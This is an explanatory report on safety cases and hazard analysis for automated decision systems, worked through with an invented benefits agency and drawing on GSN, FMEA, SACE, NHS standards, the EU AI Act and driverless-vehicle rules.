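# Safety cases for automated decision systems and the failures they assume

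## What an automated decision system and a safety case are

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Nuclear operators, railways, oil companies and arms suppliers have produced safety cases for decades, mostly to persuade a regulator or customer that a plant or machine may run. An automated decision system is software, together with the people and rules around it, that makes or recommends decisions about individual cases, such as whether a benefit continues, an insurer pays for an operation, or a car brakes. Organisations that run these systems also have to explain why the checks around them are good enough. Makers of self-driving cars already use safety cases for this, and developers of the most capable AI models have taken an interest, as Buhl, Sett and colleagues report in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024).

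### The system is the whole process

The running example in this report is an invented benefits agency that decides 100,000 claims a year. For each claim, a model reads the claimant's records and recommends stopping or continuing payment. A caseworker then confirms the recommendation or, in principle, overrules it. The agency then writes to the claimant, who may appeal.

An automated decision system includes more than its model, though people tend to call the model the system because it is the new and interesting part. The wage data must be current, and the caseworker needs the time and authority to disagree. The letter must arrive, and someone without legal training must be able to tell from it what went wrong and the deadline for objecting. Even a flawless model will stop payments to people who have since lost their jobs if it receives last year's wages, and a right of appeal does nothing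 for a claimant whose letter went to an old address. Testing the model alone would reveal neither problem.

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) says that one cause of failure in complex systems is that engineers draw the boundary around the equipment, or in AI around the algorithm, and leave out the people and institutions that deliver the service. Hazards, they argue, lie almost by definition in what a mechanism does to its environment, so nobody can discuss its safety without knowing where it will run. The US Federal Aviation Administration likewise certifies airplanes, engines and propellers, and looks at software only as part of a specific function in a specific airplane. An inspector can still ask whether the software is well made, much as one can ask whether the metal in a wing is good. Bloomfield and Rushby find that much of the discussion of AI assurance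 is limited to this kind of question.

A wide boundary makes the system slower to assess. The agency can test its model on old claims fairly quickly, but it takes much longer to find out what caseworkers do on a busy Friday or how many people never open the letter. The boundary also has to stop somewhere, and it seems sensible to include only what the agency can change. The data, model, staff, letter and appeal are then inside the boundary, while the claimant's landlord and pharmacist are outside it, where the harm happens.

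### Hazards, safeguards and what is left over

With the boundary there, the terms of safety engineering apply fairly easily. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. At the agency, the obvious hazard is a stopped payment to someone entitled to it, and the harm is the unpaid rent. Paying someone who is not entitled is also an error, and it can become a hazard if the agency later demands the money back. A failure mode is a way in which part of the system can fail. For example, the wage record is out of date, the caseworker clicks through without opening the file, or the letter gets lost.

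A safeguard is a measure meant to prevent a hazard, catch it or limit its harm. The caseworker's check and the appeal are both safeguards, but they are also parts of the system, so they have their own failure modes. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a fire-suppression system in an aircraft's electronics bay. It deals with one hazard, but engineers must also consider what happens when it fails.

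Residual risk is the risk that remains after all the safeguards are in place, and someone has to decide how much of it is acceptable. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), a risk to life must be both tolerable and "As Low As Reasonably Practicable". An organisation may therefore stop reducing a tolerable risk only when the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and it cannot use cost to justify leaving a risk at an intolerable level.

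The ministry uses "safe" to mean safe from death, physical or psychological injury, and damage to health. This definition is too narrow for a benefits agency, because a wrongly stopped benefit would count as harm only if it made the claimant ill. Bloomfield and Rushby take safety to concern any harmful effect of a system on its environment, which includes lost income. Engineers also use the more general term "assurance case" for the same kind of argument about any property, such as security or fairness.

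### Claims, arguments and evidence

In the usual British definition, given in the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), a safety case is a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues call the use and setting the scope. If the agency wrote its safety case for housing benefit and then used the same model for disability claims, the old case would no longer apply.

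Buhl and colleagues also insist that the case must end in a claim about an outcome, such as that the system is safe enough. Evidence about a process or a product, such as caseworkers completing their training or the model meeting an industry standard, doesn't amount to that claim. A system also counts as unsafe until somebody argues convincingly that it is safe.

Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, divides a safety case into three elements. The claim states the property to be established. The evidence consists of observations and measurements of the system and of how it was built. The argument explains why the evidence is enough to support the claim. It usually has layers, with a top claim resting on subclaims, those on further subclaims, and the lowest ones on evidence.

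He works through a small example from an earlier edition of the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), the manual for one way of drawing such arguments. A control system has three hazards, and the top claim is that the system is acceptably safe to operate. Three subclaims support it: the engineers have eliminated hazard H1, the probability of H2 is below one in a million per year, and the probability of H3 is below one in a thousand per year. The evidence for the first is formal verification, a mathematical proof about the design. The evidence for the other two is a fault tree analysis, which works back from an unwanted event to the combinations of component failures that could cause it.

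If all three subclaims hold, the system is safe only if there is no fourth hazard, H4. In the original diagram, the statement that the engineers have found all the hazards is an assumption, which in this notation means the author deliberately leaves it unsupported. Rushby's version makes it a claim like the others, supported by a description of the hazard analysis and an explanation of why the method should have found everything. This is better because a reviewer can challenge that support. It is probably still the weakest claim in the argument, because its evidence can only show how hard people looked for other hazards, while the evidence for H2 is about H2 itself.

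Failure probabilities used for industrial plants must be interpreted carefully when applied to an office. If a plant's control system has a one in a thousand chance of failing each year, nobody working there expects to see it fail. But if one in a thousand of the agency's decisions wrongly stops a payment, 100 people a year wrongly lose a payment.

True subclaims do not always establish the main claim, either. Rushby points out that one cannot show that an airplane is safe by showing that its wheels, rudder and wings are each safe. Similarly, a decision process can be unsafe even with an accurate model, a diligent caseworker and an open appeals office, for instance if the caseworker checks the same outdated wage record that the model used.

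A safety case makes an inductive argument, meaning that its premises strongly support the conclusion but don't guarantee it. There is no generally accepted method for assessing how strong such an argument is. Rushby wants every step from subclaims to a claim to be deductive, so that the claim must be true if the subclaims are. All the doubt would then be about the lowest-level subclaims, which people judge by weighing the evidence. He left open whether anyone could do this in practice.

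### From rules to arguments

For much of the industrial age, accidents led to safety rules. In 1862 the beam of a pumping engine broke at Hartley Colliery in England and blocked the only shaft, and 204 miners suffocated. Parliament then required at least two outlets for every seam. Such rules, together with inspection and better engineering, seem to have worked. Rushby cites an 1899 assessment that counted 561 boiler explosions in Britain between 1866 and 1875 and 317 between 1886 and 1895. Deaths fell from 636 to 185 between the same periods, although boilers ran at much higher pressures by then.

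The trouble with rules is that they respond to past accidents and can stay in force after people have forgotten the reasons for them. The 1993 guidelines for aircraft software, DO-178B, listed 66 objectives and allowed developers to use other methods if they gave a rationale showing that the system would still meet its safety objectives. Rushby explains that developers found this hard because the guidelines gave no explicit rationale for their own methods.

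The British nuclear industry was an early user of safety cases. The Windscale fire of 1957, in which a reactor that made plutonium burned for hours, led to the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and to a nuclear inspectorate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. Rushby dates the industry's use of safety cases for its designs to the 1950s and the legal duty to write them to legislation of 1965. ONR, the British nuclear regulator, enforces site licences that still require an operator to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and to review it periodically.

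*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) is broadly right that disasters drove the change: Windscale, the explosion at the Flixborough chemical plant in 1974, and the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. But the decisive idea came between disasters, in 1972, when a government committee under Lord Robens argued that those who create a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulations should set goals instead of prescribing methods. No recent accident had prompted the committee's report. Flixborough, where 28 people died, gave the idea urgency two years later. The offshore oil industry kept an older permit system until Piper Alpha, which killed 167. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the fire endorsed the Robens approach and recommended goal-based safety cases, which the industry adopted.

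By Rushby's figures, reportable accidents offshore in the UK had fallen by more than 75% within a decade. This is encouraging but inconclusive, because other things may also have changed offshore after a catastrophe of that size, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects from those of the safety case. The boiler figures have the same weakness, and they favour the opposite approach. Buhl and colleagues, who recommend safety cases, concede that there is little empirical evidence that they work, though most practitioners think they do.

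### Toulmin and the two notations

Early safety cases were narratives, and readers had trouble finding the argument in them. Computers made this worse. In the late 1970s Britain was considering an American reactor design that used computers for safety-critical functions, including the emergency shutdown. The engineers preparing the safety case realised they had no good way to fit computers into it, so they required an explicit argument from the evidence to the goals. Most authors still wrote the argument as continuous prose. As late as 1995, researchers who studied industrial safety cases reported that they always had to annotate and cross-reference them to extract the argument, which often turned out to be convincing.

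Some people working on safety cases took their account of argument from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose *The Uses of Argument* (1958) dealt with how people defend claims outside mathematics. Hitchcock and Verheij (2006), in their *Introduction* to a volume of essays on Toulmin, present his scheme as an exchange with a challenger. Suppose someone at the agency claims that the model will seldom recommend a wrongful stop. When the challenger asks what supports this, she gives data, here that the model did well on last year's claims. When the challenger asks how the data support her conclusion, she gives what Toulmin called a warrant, a general rule that permits the step. Here the warrant is that a model which did well on last year's claims will do well on this year's. If the challenger doubts the warrant, she needs backing for it, perhaps statistics showing that claims change little from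 year to year. She should also add a qualifier, such as "presumably", and a rebuttal, which names the circumstances in which the warrant would not apply, such as a change in the entitlement rules between the two years.

Two notations for safety cases were partly shaped by this influence. Researchers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s. According to the University of York's *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)*, industrial users wanted to present their reasoning at several levels of detail, so the researchers combined Toulmin's ideas with a method for breaking software requirements down into goals. A GSN diagram shows claims (called goals) as rectangles, the reasoning between them (strategies) as parallelograms, and references to evidence (solutions) as circles. Other shapes show context, assumptions and justifications. The other notation,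 Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), came from Adelard, a London consultancy. Its diagrams look much like GSN's, but CAE puts more weight on the written justification for each step and GSN more on the structure of the whole.

That difference can matter to a reviewer, because GSN lets an author connect a goal directly to its subgoals without stating the reasoning if the author thinks it obvious. Rushby worries that different readers will then silently supply different reasoning. He also regrets Toulmin's influence. Toulmin had in mind disputes in fields such as ethics and aesthetics, where people may not agree on the premises, and his scheme gives up the separation of logic from subject matter that lets anyone check an inference without being an expert in the field. The complaint is fair for the upper layers of a safety case, but Toulmin's slot for a rebuttal is useful because it requires the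 author to write down when the argument would fail. Neither notation makes an argument true, and the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group cautions that a GSN diagram only documents what its author asserts.

Even if the benefits agency's diagram is flawless, with evidence under every hazard, it helps claimants only if the agency anticipated the ways they actually lose money and the caseworker or appeals office would notice when that happens. A lost letter may well meet both conditions, but an income rule that wrongly stops payment to the same kind of claimant every month, while everyone follows the procedure, may not.

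## How organisations argue that their safeguards are sufficient

Whether that income rule counts as a failure depends on choices the agency makes before it collects any evidence. Organisations mostly write safety cases in the same order, starting with the scope and ending with a signature and a list of events that would reopen the case. Early mistakes matter most because everything later builds on them.

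### From scope to sign-off

The agency would begin by writing down which decisions the case covers, which version of the model it uses, and the conditions it relies on, such as how many files a caseworker handles in a day. This description has to match how people actually work. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from intensive care. Under the written procedure, nurses need a prescription before they start an infusion, but in an emergency a doctor may give a spoken order and write the prescription later. A designer who knew only the procedure might build software that blocks the infusion until there is a prescription.

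The organisation next sets out its top claim and the acceptance criterion. Nobody can test a claim that a system is "acceptably safe" until someone has decided how much harm is acceptable. Habli and colleagues describe a satellite system that detects wildfires and alerts the emergency services. It must identify 95% of the active fires that its instrument captures in the area, locate each within 200 metres, and alert the services within three hours of the fire starting. For false alarms, the engineers used an existing alert service as the benchmark and set the limit at its average of 52 a month. Such a benchmark is easy to defend because nobody ends up worse off, but it also carries over any flaws in the existing service.

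The hazard list for the wildfire system has two entries. The services may miss a fire, or they may drive to a fire that doesn't exist and be unavailable for a real one. The search for safeguards against each hazard follows a customary order of preference: removing the hazard by design if possible, controlling what remains, and only then relying on warnings and training.

Each safeguard needs evidence that it works. To test the caseworkers' check, someone has to give them files with known errors and count how many they catch. In another example from Habli and colleagues, a model recommended doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. A sudden change of dose can cause serious harm. On the same patient cases, clinicians had made large changes 3% of the time, and the model would have made them 35%. The developers changed the training to penalise large changes,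 and the model's figure fell to 8%.

This is good evidence because it measures the hazard itself. But the 8% rate is more than twice the clinicians' rate, and it describes what the model would have recommended for past patients. Whether 8% is low enough depends on the acceptance criterion, which the developers need to have set beforehand.

Finally, someone with the authority to refuse reviews the residual risk and signs the safety case. It should also list the events that would void the signature, such as a new model version, a change in the entitlement rules, or a caseload above the level assumed in the scope.

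### The agency's case in eight claims

Suppose the agency follows these steps for housing benefit, and its model recommends stopping about 10,000 of the 100,000 payments it assesses in a year. The case might then read as follows.

1. The process for stopping housing benefit is acceptably safe. This follows from claims 2, 3, 7 and 8.
2. The only serious hazards are a wrongly stopped payment and a demand for money that the claimant has already spent in good faith. Evidence: a workshop with caseworkers and three years of complaints.
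3. At most 100 claimants a year are still wrongly without their payment eight weeks after it stopped. This follows from claims 4, 5 and 6.
4. The model recommends at most 1,000 wrongful stops a year. Evidence: on 5,000 closed claims, it recommended stopping 50 payments that staff had continued.
5. Caseworkers catch at least 80% of these before the letter goes out. Evidence: in an exercise, they found 80 of the 100 errors that managers had planted in files.
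6. Appeals restore at least 75% of the remaining payments within eight weeks. Evidence: last year, three-quarters of the entitled claimants who appealed had their money back by then.
7. The agency never reclaims an overpayment that its own error caused. Evidence: a written rule, and an audit of 200 repayment demands that found no breach.
8. The agency will notice within three months if any of claims 2 to 7 stops being true. Evidence: a quarterly report on complaints, overrides and appeals.

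The step from claims 4, 5 and 6 to claim 3 is arithmetic. Of 1,000 wrongful recommendations, caseworkers catch 800 and appeals restore another 150 payments, so 50 people are wrongly left without payments, half the permitted number. The step is deductive, as Rushby wants, so all the doubt lies in claims 4, 5 and 6.

Some of that doubt does not matter much. An exercise with 100 planted errors is small, so the true catch rate could plausibly be as low as 71%. The safety case would still hold at that rate, with about 73 people left at the end.

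The agency's safety case could still fail because of problems that no margin of error shows. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 errors come from outdated wage records, and the caseworker sees the same outdated record as the model. Caseworkers could not find these errors by reading the file carefully, as they could the planted ones. If they catch none of the 400 and 80% of the rest, 520 wrongful stops go out instead of 200, and 130 people are still without money after eight weeks. Claim 6 has a similar gap because the appeal records cover only people who appealed. If half of the people whose payments were wrongly stopped never appeal, appeals restore 75 of the 200 payments and leave 125 people without theirs. Either problem alone would put the agency over its limit.

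The criterion also doesn't count the 150 claimants who win their appeals towards the 100, even though they may have gone nearly two months without rent money. A director who signs the case accepts this too, whether or not anyone mentions it.

Claim 4 has the most problematic evidence. The agency tested the model against staff decisions, so it found only the errors that staff had not made themselves. For example, a supermarket worker paid every four weeks gets thirteen pay packets a year, so two of them arrive in the same calendar month. The agency's rule counts income by calendar month, so the agency stops her benefit for that month because she seems to have earned twice as much. Staff have always applied the rule this way and the model has learned to do the same, so the test scores the stop as correct. Pay cycles differ between employers, so this can happen to somebody every month, and none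 of these people are among the 1,000.

### What the frameworks for AI add

Habli and colleagues at the University of York call their argument BIG, for balanced, integrated and grounded. It is a template in Goal Structuring Notation that links four arguments, each with its own top claim. The ethics argument is at the top. One or more arguments about the safety of whole systems come next, following York's SACE method for autonomous systems, and arguments about the models inside those systems come last. A model trained for one purpose must meet the safety requirements assigned to it in the system argument. For a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, the claim is that its capabilities do not cause unacceptable outcomes, either because the model cannot do the harmful thing or because controls prevent it.

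The links let a reviewer trace a number in a test report back to the harm it is supposed to limit. In the sepsis example, the training procedure includes a penalty because of a named clinical hazard. The agency's case has no such link for its figure of 1,000 wrongful recommendations, which is just the result the model achieved.

Habli and colleagues also attach a separate "confidence argument" to the hazard list, explaining how the list was drawn up and reviewed and how it is kept up to date. At the agency, this would go under claim 2, which is currently supported by a workshop and some old complaints. The system argument must also cover what happens outside the conditions the designers planned for, which none of the agency's eight claims address.

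The ethics argument changes what the case is about the most. It starts from four principles of medical ethics (justice, doing good, avoiding harm, and respect for people's autonomy), and its top claim is that benefits, tolerable residual risks and limits on autonomy are distributed equitably among everyone affected. Two supporting claims are that no group unacceptably bears risk without benefit, and that the system does not entrench existing inequalities. The agency's limit of 100 people a year would be acceptable under claim 3 even if all 100 worked for the same three supermarkets, but under the ethics argument someone would have to justify that concentration.

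Habli and colleagues concede that there are few practical methods for turning ethical principles into concrete requirements, and they say that case studies on actual AI systems are urgently needed. BIG is useful for finding gaps in an argument, but it has yet to show that organisations can fill them well.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) at Data61, part of Australia's national science agency, reviewed 112 studies for *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems*. They sorted the studies' claims, arguments and evidence into types that can be combined to build a new case. A claim may be that a system is safe outright, that it is safe compared with something else, that it is safe within stated limits, or that it is safe because it lacks the ability to do harm. The types overlap, and a single case will normally use several. The paper also provides patterns for situations that recur with AI and illustrates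 the framework with a government system that evaluates tenders.

Two of these situations apply to the agency. One is that there may be no reliable record of the right answers. Developers then compare the AI with an existing human or automated process, and Lee and colleagues point out that often nobody formally certified that process either. The test behind claim 4 is this kind of comparison, although the claim is worded as if the test checked the AI against the right answers.

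The model may also change without the owner's consent. If the agency rents a language model from a supplier, the supplier can update it overnight, and the test on 5,000 closed claims will then have been run on a model that is no longer in use. Unlike an aircraft manufacturer, which can freeze its own software after certification, the agency can't freeze the supplier's model. Claim 8 is therefore as important as the others, but it has the weakest evidence, because a report on complaints, overrides and appeals covers only problems that somebody has already noticed.

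The literature may not help much with keeping a safety case true after approval. Of the 112 studies mapped by Lee and colleagues, about 40 draw directly on tests, user studies and similar evaluations, and fewer than 20 on data from real operation. A count of academic papers is weak evidence of what companies do internally, but it suggests that people have thought harder about getting a case approved than about keeping it true.

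### The choice of top claim

An organisation can use the same method to argue for something other than safety. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, recommends the method in its guidance on explaining AI decisions, written with the Alan Turing Institute. In *Annexe 5* of that guidance, the top-level goal may be fairness, responsibility, safety and performance, or benefit to society. The guidance is under review because of the Data (Use and Access) Act.

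The ICO's example of a fairness claim is that the outcome a model predicts, or the measurable stand-in for it, does not reflect structural bias or discrimination. At the agency, the outcome is whether a claimant has lost her entitlement, and the stand-in is whether staff stopped her payment. A safety case can easily rely on this stand-in without defending it, as claim 4 does. A fairness case would have to include an argument that past stops were unbiased and documents showing how the developers checked this.

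Someone might discover the four-weekly pay rule that way, but only if they compared claimants by pay cycle, which equality law gives them no particular reason to do. Habli and colleagues warn that legal lists of protected characteristics are often too coarse to identify smaller groups that a system treats unfairly.

The ICO also sees assurance cases as a way of explaining decisions. A claimant could receive a plain summary of why the agency considers its process sound, while auditors see the full argument and the confidential evidence. Both versions explain how the agency built and checked the process, but the supermarket worker would still need to know why her own payment stopped.

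The table shows how four possible top claims would treat her case.

| Top claim | What counts as a failure | The four-weekly pay rule |
|---|---|---|
| The process is safe | A stop that harms someone entitled to the payment | A failure only if "entitled" means more than "entitled under the agency's rule" |
| The process is fair | A burden on one group without good reason | A failure, if anyone compares claimants by pay cycle |
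| The process is lawful | A decision that the law does not permit | No failure if the legislation itself prescribes the calendar month |
| The process is no worse than staff | More wrongful stops than staff made before | No failure, because staff applied the same rule |

"No worse than staff" is the weakest of the four here, because the comparison doesn't reveal mistakes that the staff and the model share. It is also the most tempting, because the agency already has the data. The agency can catch the rule with a safety claim, but only if it judges entitlement by something other than its own past decisions, for example by having a benefits lawyer reassess a random sample of stopped payments from scratch. That costs money and produces a smaller sample, but the agency would still learn more about wrongful stops from it than from another 5,000 closed claims.

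### Who requires these arguments

In English health care, both the manufacturers and the users of health IT systems have to manage the systems' risks. The standard DCB0129 applies to manufacturers, and DCB0160 applies to the hospitals, surgeries and care providers that use the systems. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, a manufacturer must run a proportionate process for managing clinical risk, keep clinical safety documentation and appoint a clinical safety officer. The central documents under both standards are a hazard log and a clinical safety case report. This division makes sense because a manufacturer can test its software but doesn't know, for example, how many nurses a particular ward has at night.

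For now, health and care bodies must only "have regard to" the two standards, according to the supporting information for NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards*. The review itself, less precisely, describes compliance as a requirement of the Health and Social Care Act 2012. Parliament has since changed the general duty from having regard to standards to complying with them, from July 2025, and allowed it to cover IT suppliers, from February 2026. NHS England expects future revisions of the two standards to use these powers.

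The current versions of the standards date from 2018. NHS England gives several reasons for reviewing them. AI, including software that listens to consultations, brings risks that the standards do not adequately address. Developers now release software in short cycles instead of designing, building and delivering a system once. Care also increasingly depends on connected systems and on data shared between organisations, which can cause harm in new ways.

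NHS England also held 11 focus groups in 2025. All of them wanted clinical risk management to remain mandatory, and all identified important gaps, including AI governance, complex interactions between systems, and digital inclusion. Participants asked for stronger monitoring after a system goes live and considered current enforcement insufficient. A failure like the four-weekly pay rule, which involves no malfunction and appears only in use, would fall into several of these gaps. The public consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026. NHS England has promised a report with its proposed changes but appears not to have published it by early October.

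The EU's AI Act, by contrast, puts the main duty on the provider, usually the company that develops the system. Article 9 requires a risk management process for high-risk systems, but not a safety case as such. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, which predates this summer's amendments to the Act, the provider must first reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls for those it cannot eliminate, and then supply information and, where appropriate, training. The remaining risk must be acceptable for each hazard and overall, but the article gives no number for what is acceptable. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes deciding this using proportionality and the British principle of reducing risk as low as reasonably practicable.

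Article 9 is also limited to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through the system's design or development, or by supplying adequate technical information. In the agency's case, this probably includes a model that copies a bad income rule, but mostly excludes problems such as an overworked caseworker or a letter sent to an old address. Those fall to the agency under other provisions, including the rules on human oversight. A provider could therefore meet Article 9 in full without anyone having made an argument about the whole process.

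None of this applies yet, because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, which would include the agency's model. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products already covered by EU safety law.

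Self-driving cars have the most explicit requirement for a safety case. On 24 June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. A manufacturer must present a structured safety case, with claims, arguments and evidence, and an audited safety management system. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese co-chair of the working group said during the drafting that the rules rely more on the safety case, the management system and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests.

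Britain is adding its own principles, which the transport secretary must take into account under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 when deciding whether a car can drive itself safely and legally. The Department for Transport's June consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), contains ten draft principles. Cars should obey traffic law, keep control, respond to hazards, adapt to road and weather conditions, behave predictably, and interact safely with other road users and the emergency services. They should also improve road safety without disproportionately raising the risk for any group, operate only within their design limits, and suit the territory where they drive. The safety standard is that of "careful and competent human drivers".

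The department's draft also uses people as the benchmark, as "no worse than staff" does, but it specifies British drivers who follow the rules and are neither drunk nor distracted. Average drivers include some who are, so the choice of benchmark could make a large difference. The department cites research by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, reporting 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles. It takes this as evidence that the cars outperform an average driver, but says much less about how they compare with a careful one. The agency could likewise compare its system with staff on an overloaded Friday or with staff who have enough time to read the file.

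The department decided against a numerical target, for good reasons. British deployments will be too small for some years to yield statistically significant results, police collision data are unreliable in some regions, and crash figures are available only after the car is on the road. Authorisation therefore depends on how the cars behave. The department considers that if they behave like careful and competent drivers, they will collectively be as safe as such drivers and the roads will become safer.

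In Toulmin's terms, this is the warrant of the whole argument, and the consultation paper offers little direct backing for it. The law provides a later check by requiring the transport secretary to assess the fleet's actual performance every year. But the department drew most of the behaviours from what people associate with good human driving, even though it expects automated cars to drive differently from humans in some situations and to introduce different risks. The list may therefore not cover mistakes that no human driver would make.

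## Which failures a hazard analysis looks for

The British transport department compiled its draft principles largely by asking what good drivers do. Engineers usually use a written method to list hazards and failures, and what they list depends largely on the method. Some methods start with the parts of a system and work up from the ways each part can fail. Others start with the harm and work down to the decisions that could cause it. At the benefits agency, the two approaches produce noticeably different lists.

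### One row of a failure analysis

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with the individual steps of a process. A team lists the steps and every way it can think of that each one might go wrong. For each of these failure modes, it notes the causes and the effect on the final outcome. The method goes back to a US military procedure of 1949, and Ford brought it into car manufacturing in the 1970s, according to the *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022).

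The team then scores each failure mode for occurrence, severity and lack of detectability, which is the chance that a failure goes unnoticed. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) gives scales for hospital use. Occurrence runs from fewer than 0.01% of cases to more than 5%, and lack of detectability runs from below one in 10,000 to above one in five. Teams commonly convert each rating to a number from 1 to 10 and multiply the three numbers. The agency's row for outdated wage records might look like this.

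| Entry | The agency's row |
|---|---|
| Step | The model reads the claimant's wage record |
| Failure mode | The record is several months old |
| Cause | The employer reports wages late |
| Effect | The model recommends stopping the payment of someone who has lost her job, and she cannot pay her rent |
| Safeguard | The caseworker reads the file before the letter goes out |
| Occurrence | 400 in 100,000 payments, or 0.4%: score 6 |
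| Severity | Several weeks without rent money: score 7 |
| Lack of detectability | The caseworker sees the same old record: score 10 |
| Product | 420 out of a possible 1,000 |

The detectability score is the most informative entry. In the exercise with planted errors, caseworkers missed one error in five. If the team had overlooked the shared record and relied on that result, the score would have been at the edge of the worst band on the hospital scale, even though the miss rate sounds respectable for an office.

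The team would now look for a remedy, such as having staff fetch a new wage record on the day the letter goes out and compare it with the old one. That might lower the detectability score to 3 and the product to 126. The team would then move on to the row with the next highest product. The products can only rank the rows, since a row with 420 isn't twice as bad as a row with 210, but an agency that can't fix everything at once needs a ranking to decide what to fix first.

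A machine-learning step fits easily into such a table. In the medical paper's example, a model misses a tumour on a scan and no experienced specialist looks at the image before treatment.

The four-weekly pay rule is harder to list as a failure. The step is "add up the claimant's wages for the calendar month", and it can fail if a payslip is missing or the sum is wrong. In the supermarket worker's case every payslip is there and the sum is right, so the team has nothing to write under "failure mode". The team could list the rule if it defined the step by its purpose, which is to find out whether she can still pay her rent without help. Counting by calendar month would then be one way of getting the answer wrong. But people usually take the steps from the procedure manual, which prescribes counting by calendar month.

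The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* concludes that FMEA cannot detect complex, system-level ethical failures. This is slightly too strong, since a team that described its steps by their purpose might find some of them, but most teams' analyses would miss them.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) extends FMEA to human, organisational and governance causes. These include unclear escalation paths, incomplete classification of incidents, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence against it. Using this version, the agency would list the caseworker who clicks through without opening the file. But the paper mostly treats these conditions as affecting whether people detect and contain a technical failure, and the pay rule involves no technical failure.

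### Accurate outputs that cause harm

A hazard contribution mode is a way a component's output can bring the wider system into a hazardous state. In *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, Smith, Denney and Pai (2020) distinguish four modes, based on whether developers would expect the output from what they saw in testing and whether it is accurate, meaning close enough to a reference value such as the right answer.

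- **Expected, with error.** Small sensor errors add up, and a lane-keeping system judges the edge of the lane to be farther away than it is.
- **Unexpected, with error.** A car that detects pedestrians well on average misses one in dark clothes against a dark background.
- **Unexpected and accurate.** An unmanned aircraft has learned that banking left is a good way to avoid collisions. It banks left when another aircraft approaches head-on, although the rules of the air require both to bank right.
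- **Expected and accurate.** A lane-keeping system measures the distance to a lane marking correctly, but road workers have removed that marking, and the car drifts into the next lane.

The pay rule belongs in the last group. The model recommends what staff would have decided, as it did in testing, and the claimant loses her rent money. An FMEA team would have left this row blank, but a team using these modes has to ask which correct outputs could do harm.

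The analysis still depends on someone recognising the dangerous conditions beforehand. Smith and colleagues trace accurate but harmful outputs to conditions that an earlier safety analysis had identified as dangerous but that developers left out of the training data or the model's objective. Their remedies are to include those conditions or penalise them during training. Developers can't apply either remedy to a month with two paydays if nobody at the agency has identified it as dangerous. Smith and colleagues say that their list of failure modes is incomplete, omits interactions between components, and should accompany FMEA rather than replace it.

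### Hazards inside and outside the intended setting

York's SACE method is meant for systems that decide without direct human control, so the agency would have to adapt it. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into eight stages, three of which are relevant to the list of failures.

In Stage 2, analysts take each decision the system makes and tabulate the outcome for each combination of the actual state of the world, the system's estimate of that state and the options open to it. For example, a robot with an object in its path will hit the object if it fails to detect it and drives on, or if it detects it and drives on anyway. The table therefore includes bad decisions based on correct information.

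The agency's table would contain the combination "claimant entitled, records show income above the limit, payment stopped". Analysts would list this combination before identifying a possible cause, such as an old wage record or a second payday. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes a companion method for finding decisions that would be undesirable even if the system had complete and accurate information about the world.

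Stage 6 deals with hazardous failures. Hawkins and colleagues warn that a design can meet every safety requirement and still do something hazardous under certain conditions. In their example, a shuttle bus uses cameras to keep its distance from the footpath, and the cameras work badly in strong, low sunlight. Analysts look for these problems with FMEA or with a list of prompts such as "more", "less" and "part of", which they apply to each element of the design. One suggested addition to the list, "erroneous but credible", fits the outdated wage record well, because an old salary looks just as plausible as a current one. But analysts at this stage look for deviations from intended behaviour, and counting by calendar month is not a deviation, because the agency intends it.

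Stage 7 covers operation outside the setting the engineers designed the system for. A storm may blow a drone out to sea, or a farm robot built for rain but not snow may have to classify sleet. Analysts describe conditions beyond the boundary of this setting and check that the system detects the boundary in time. They also examine how it hands over control, and choose a strategy that keeps the risk low until it is back inside. At the agency, the supermarket worker is well inside the boundary, but a claimant with foreign earnings might be outside it, and the model should pass her file to a person. Hawkins and colleagues concede that analysts can only examine outside conditions that they can imagine.

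The car industry has separate standards for faults and for harm that occurs without a fault. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) compares their definitions. ISO 26262, the standard for faults, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour, and malfunctioning as failure or unintended behaviour with respect to the design intent. Koopman and Widen argue that this implicitly assumes a system is safe if it perfectly implements its design intent.

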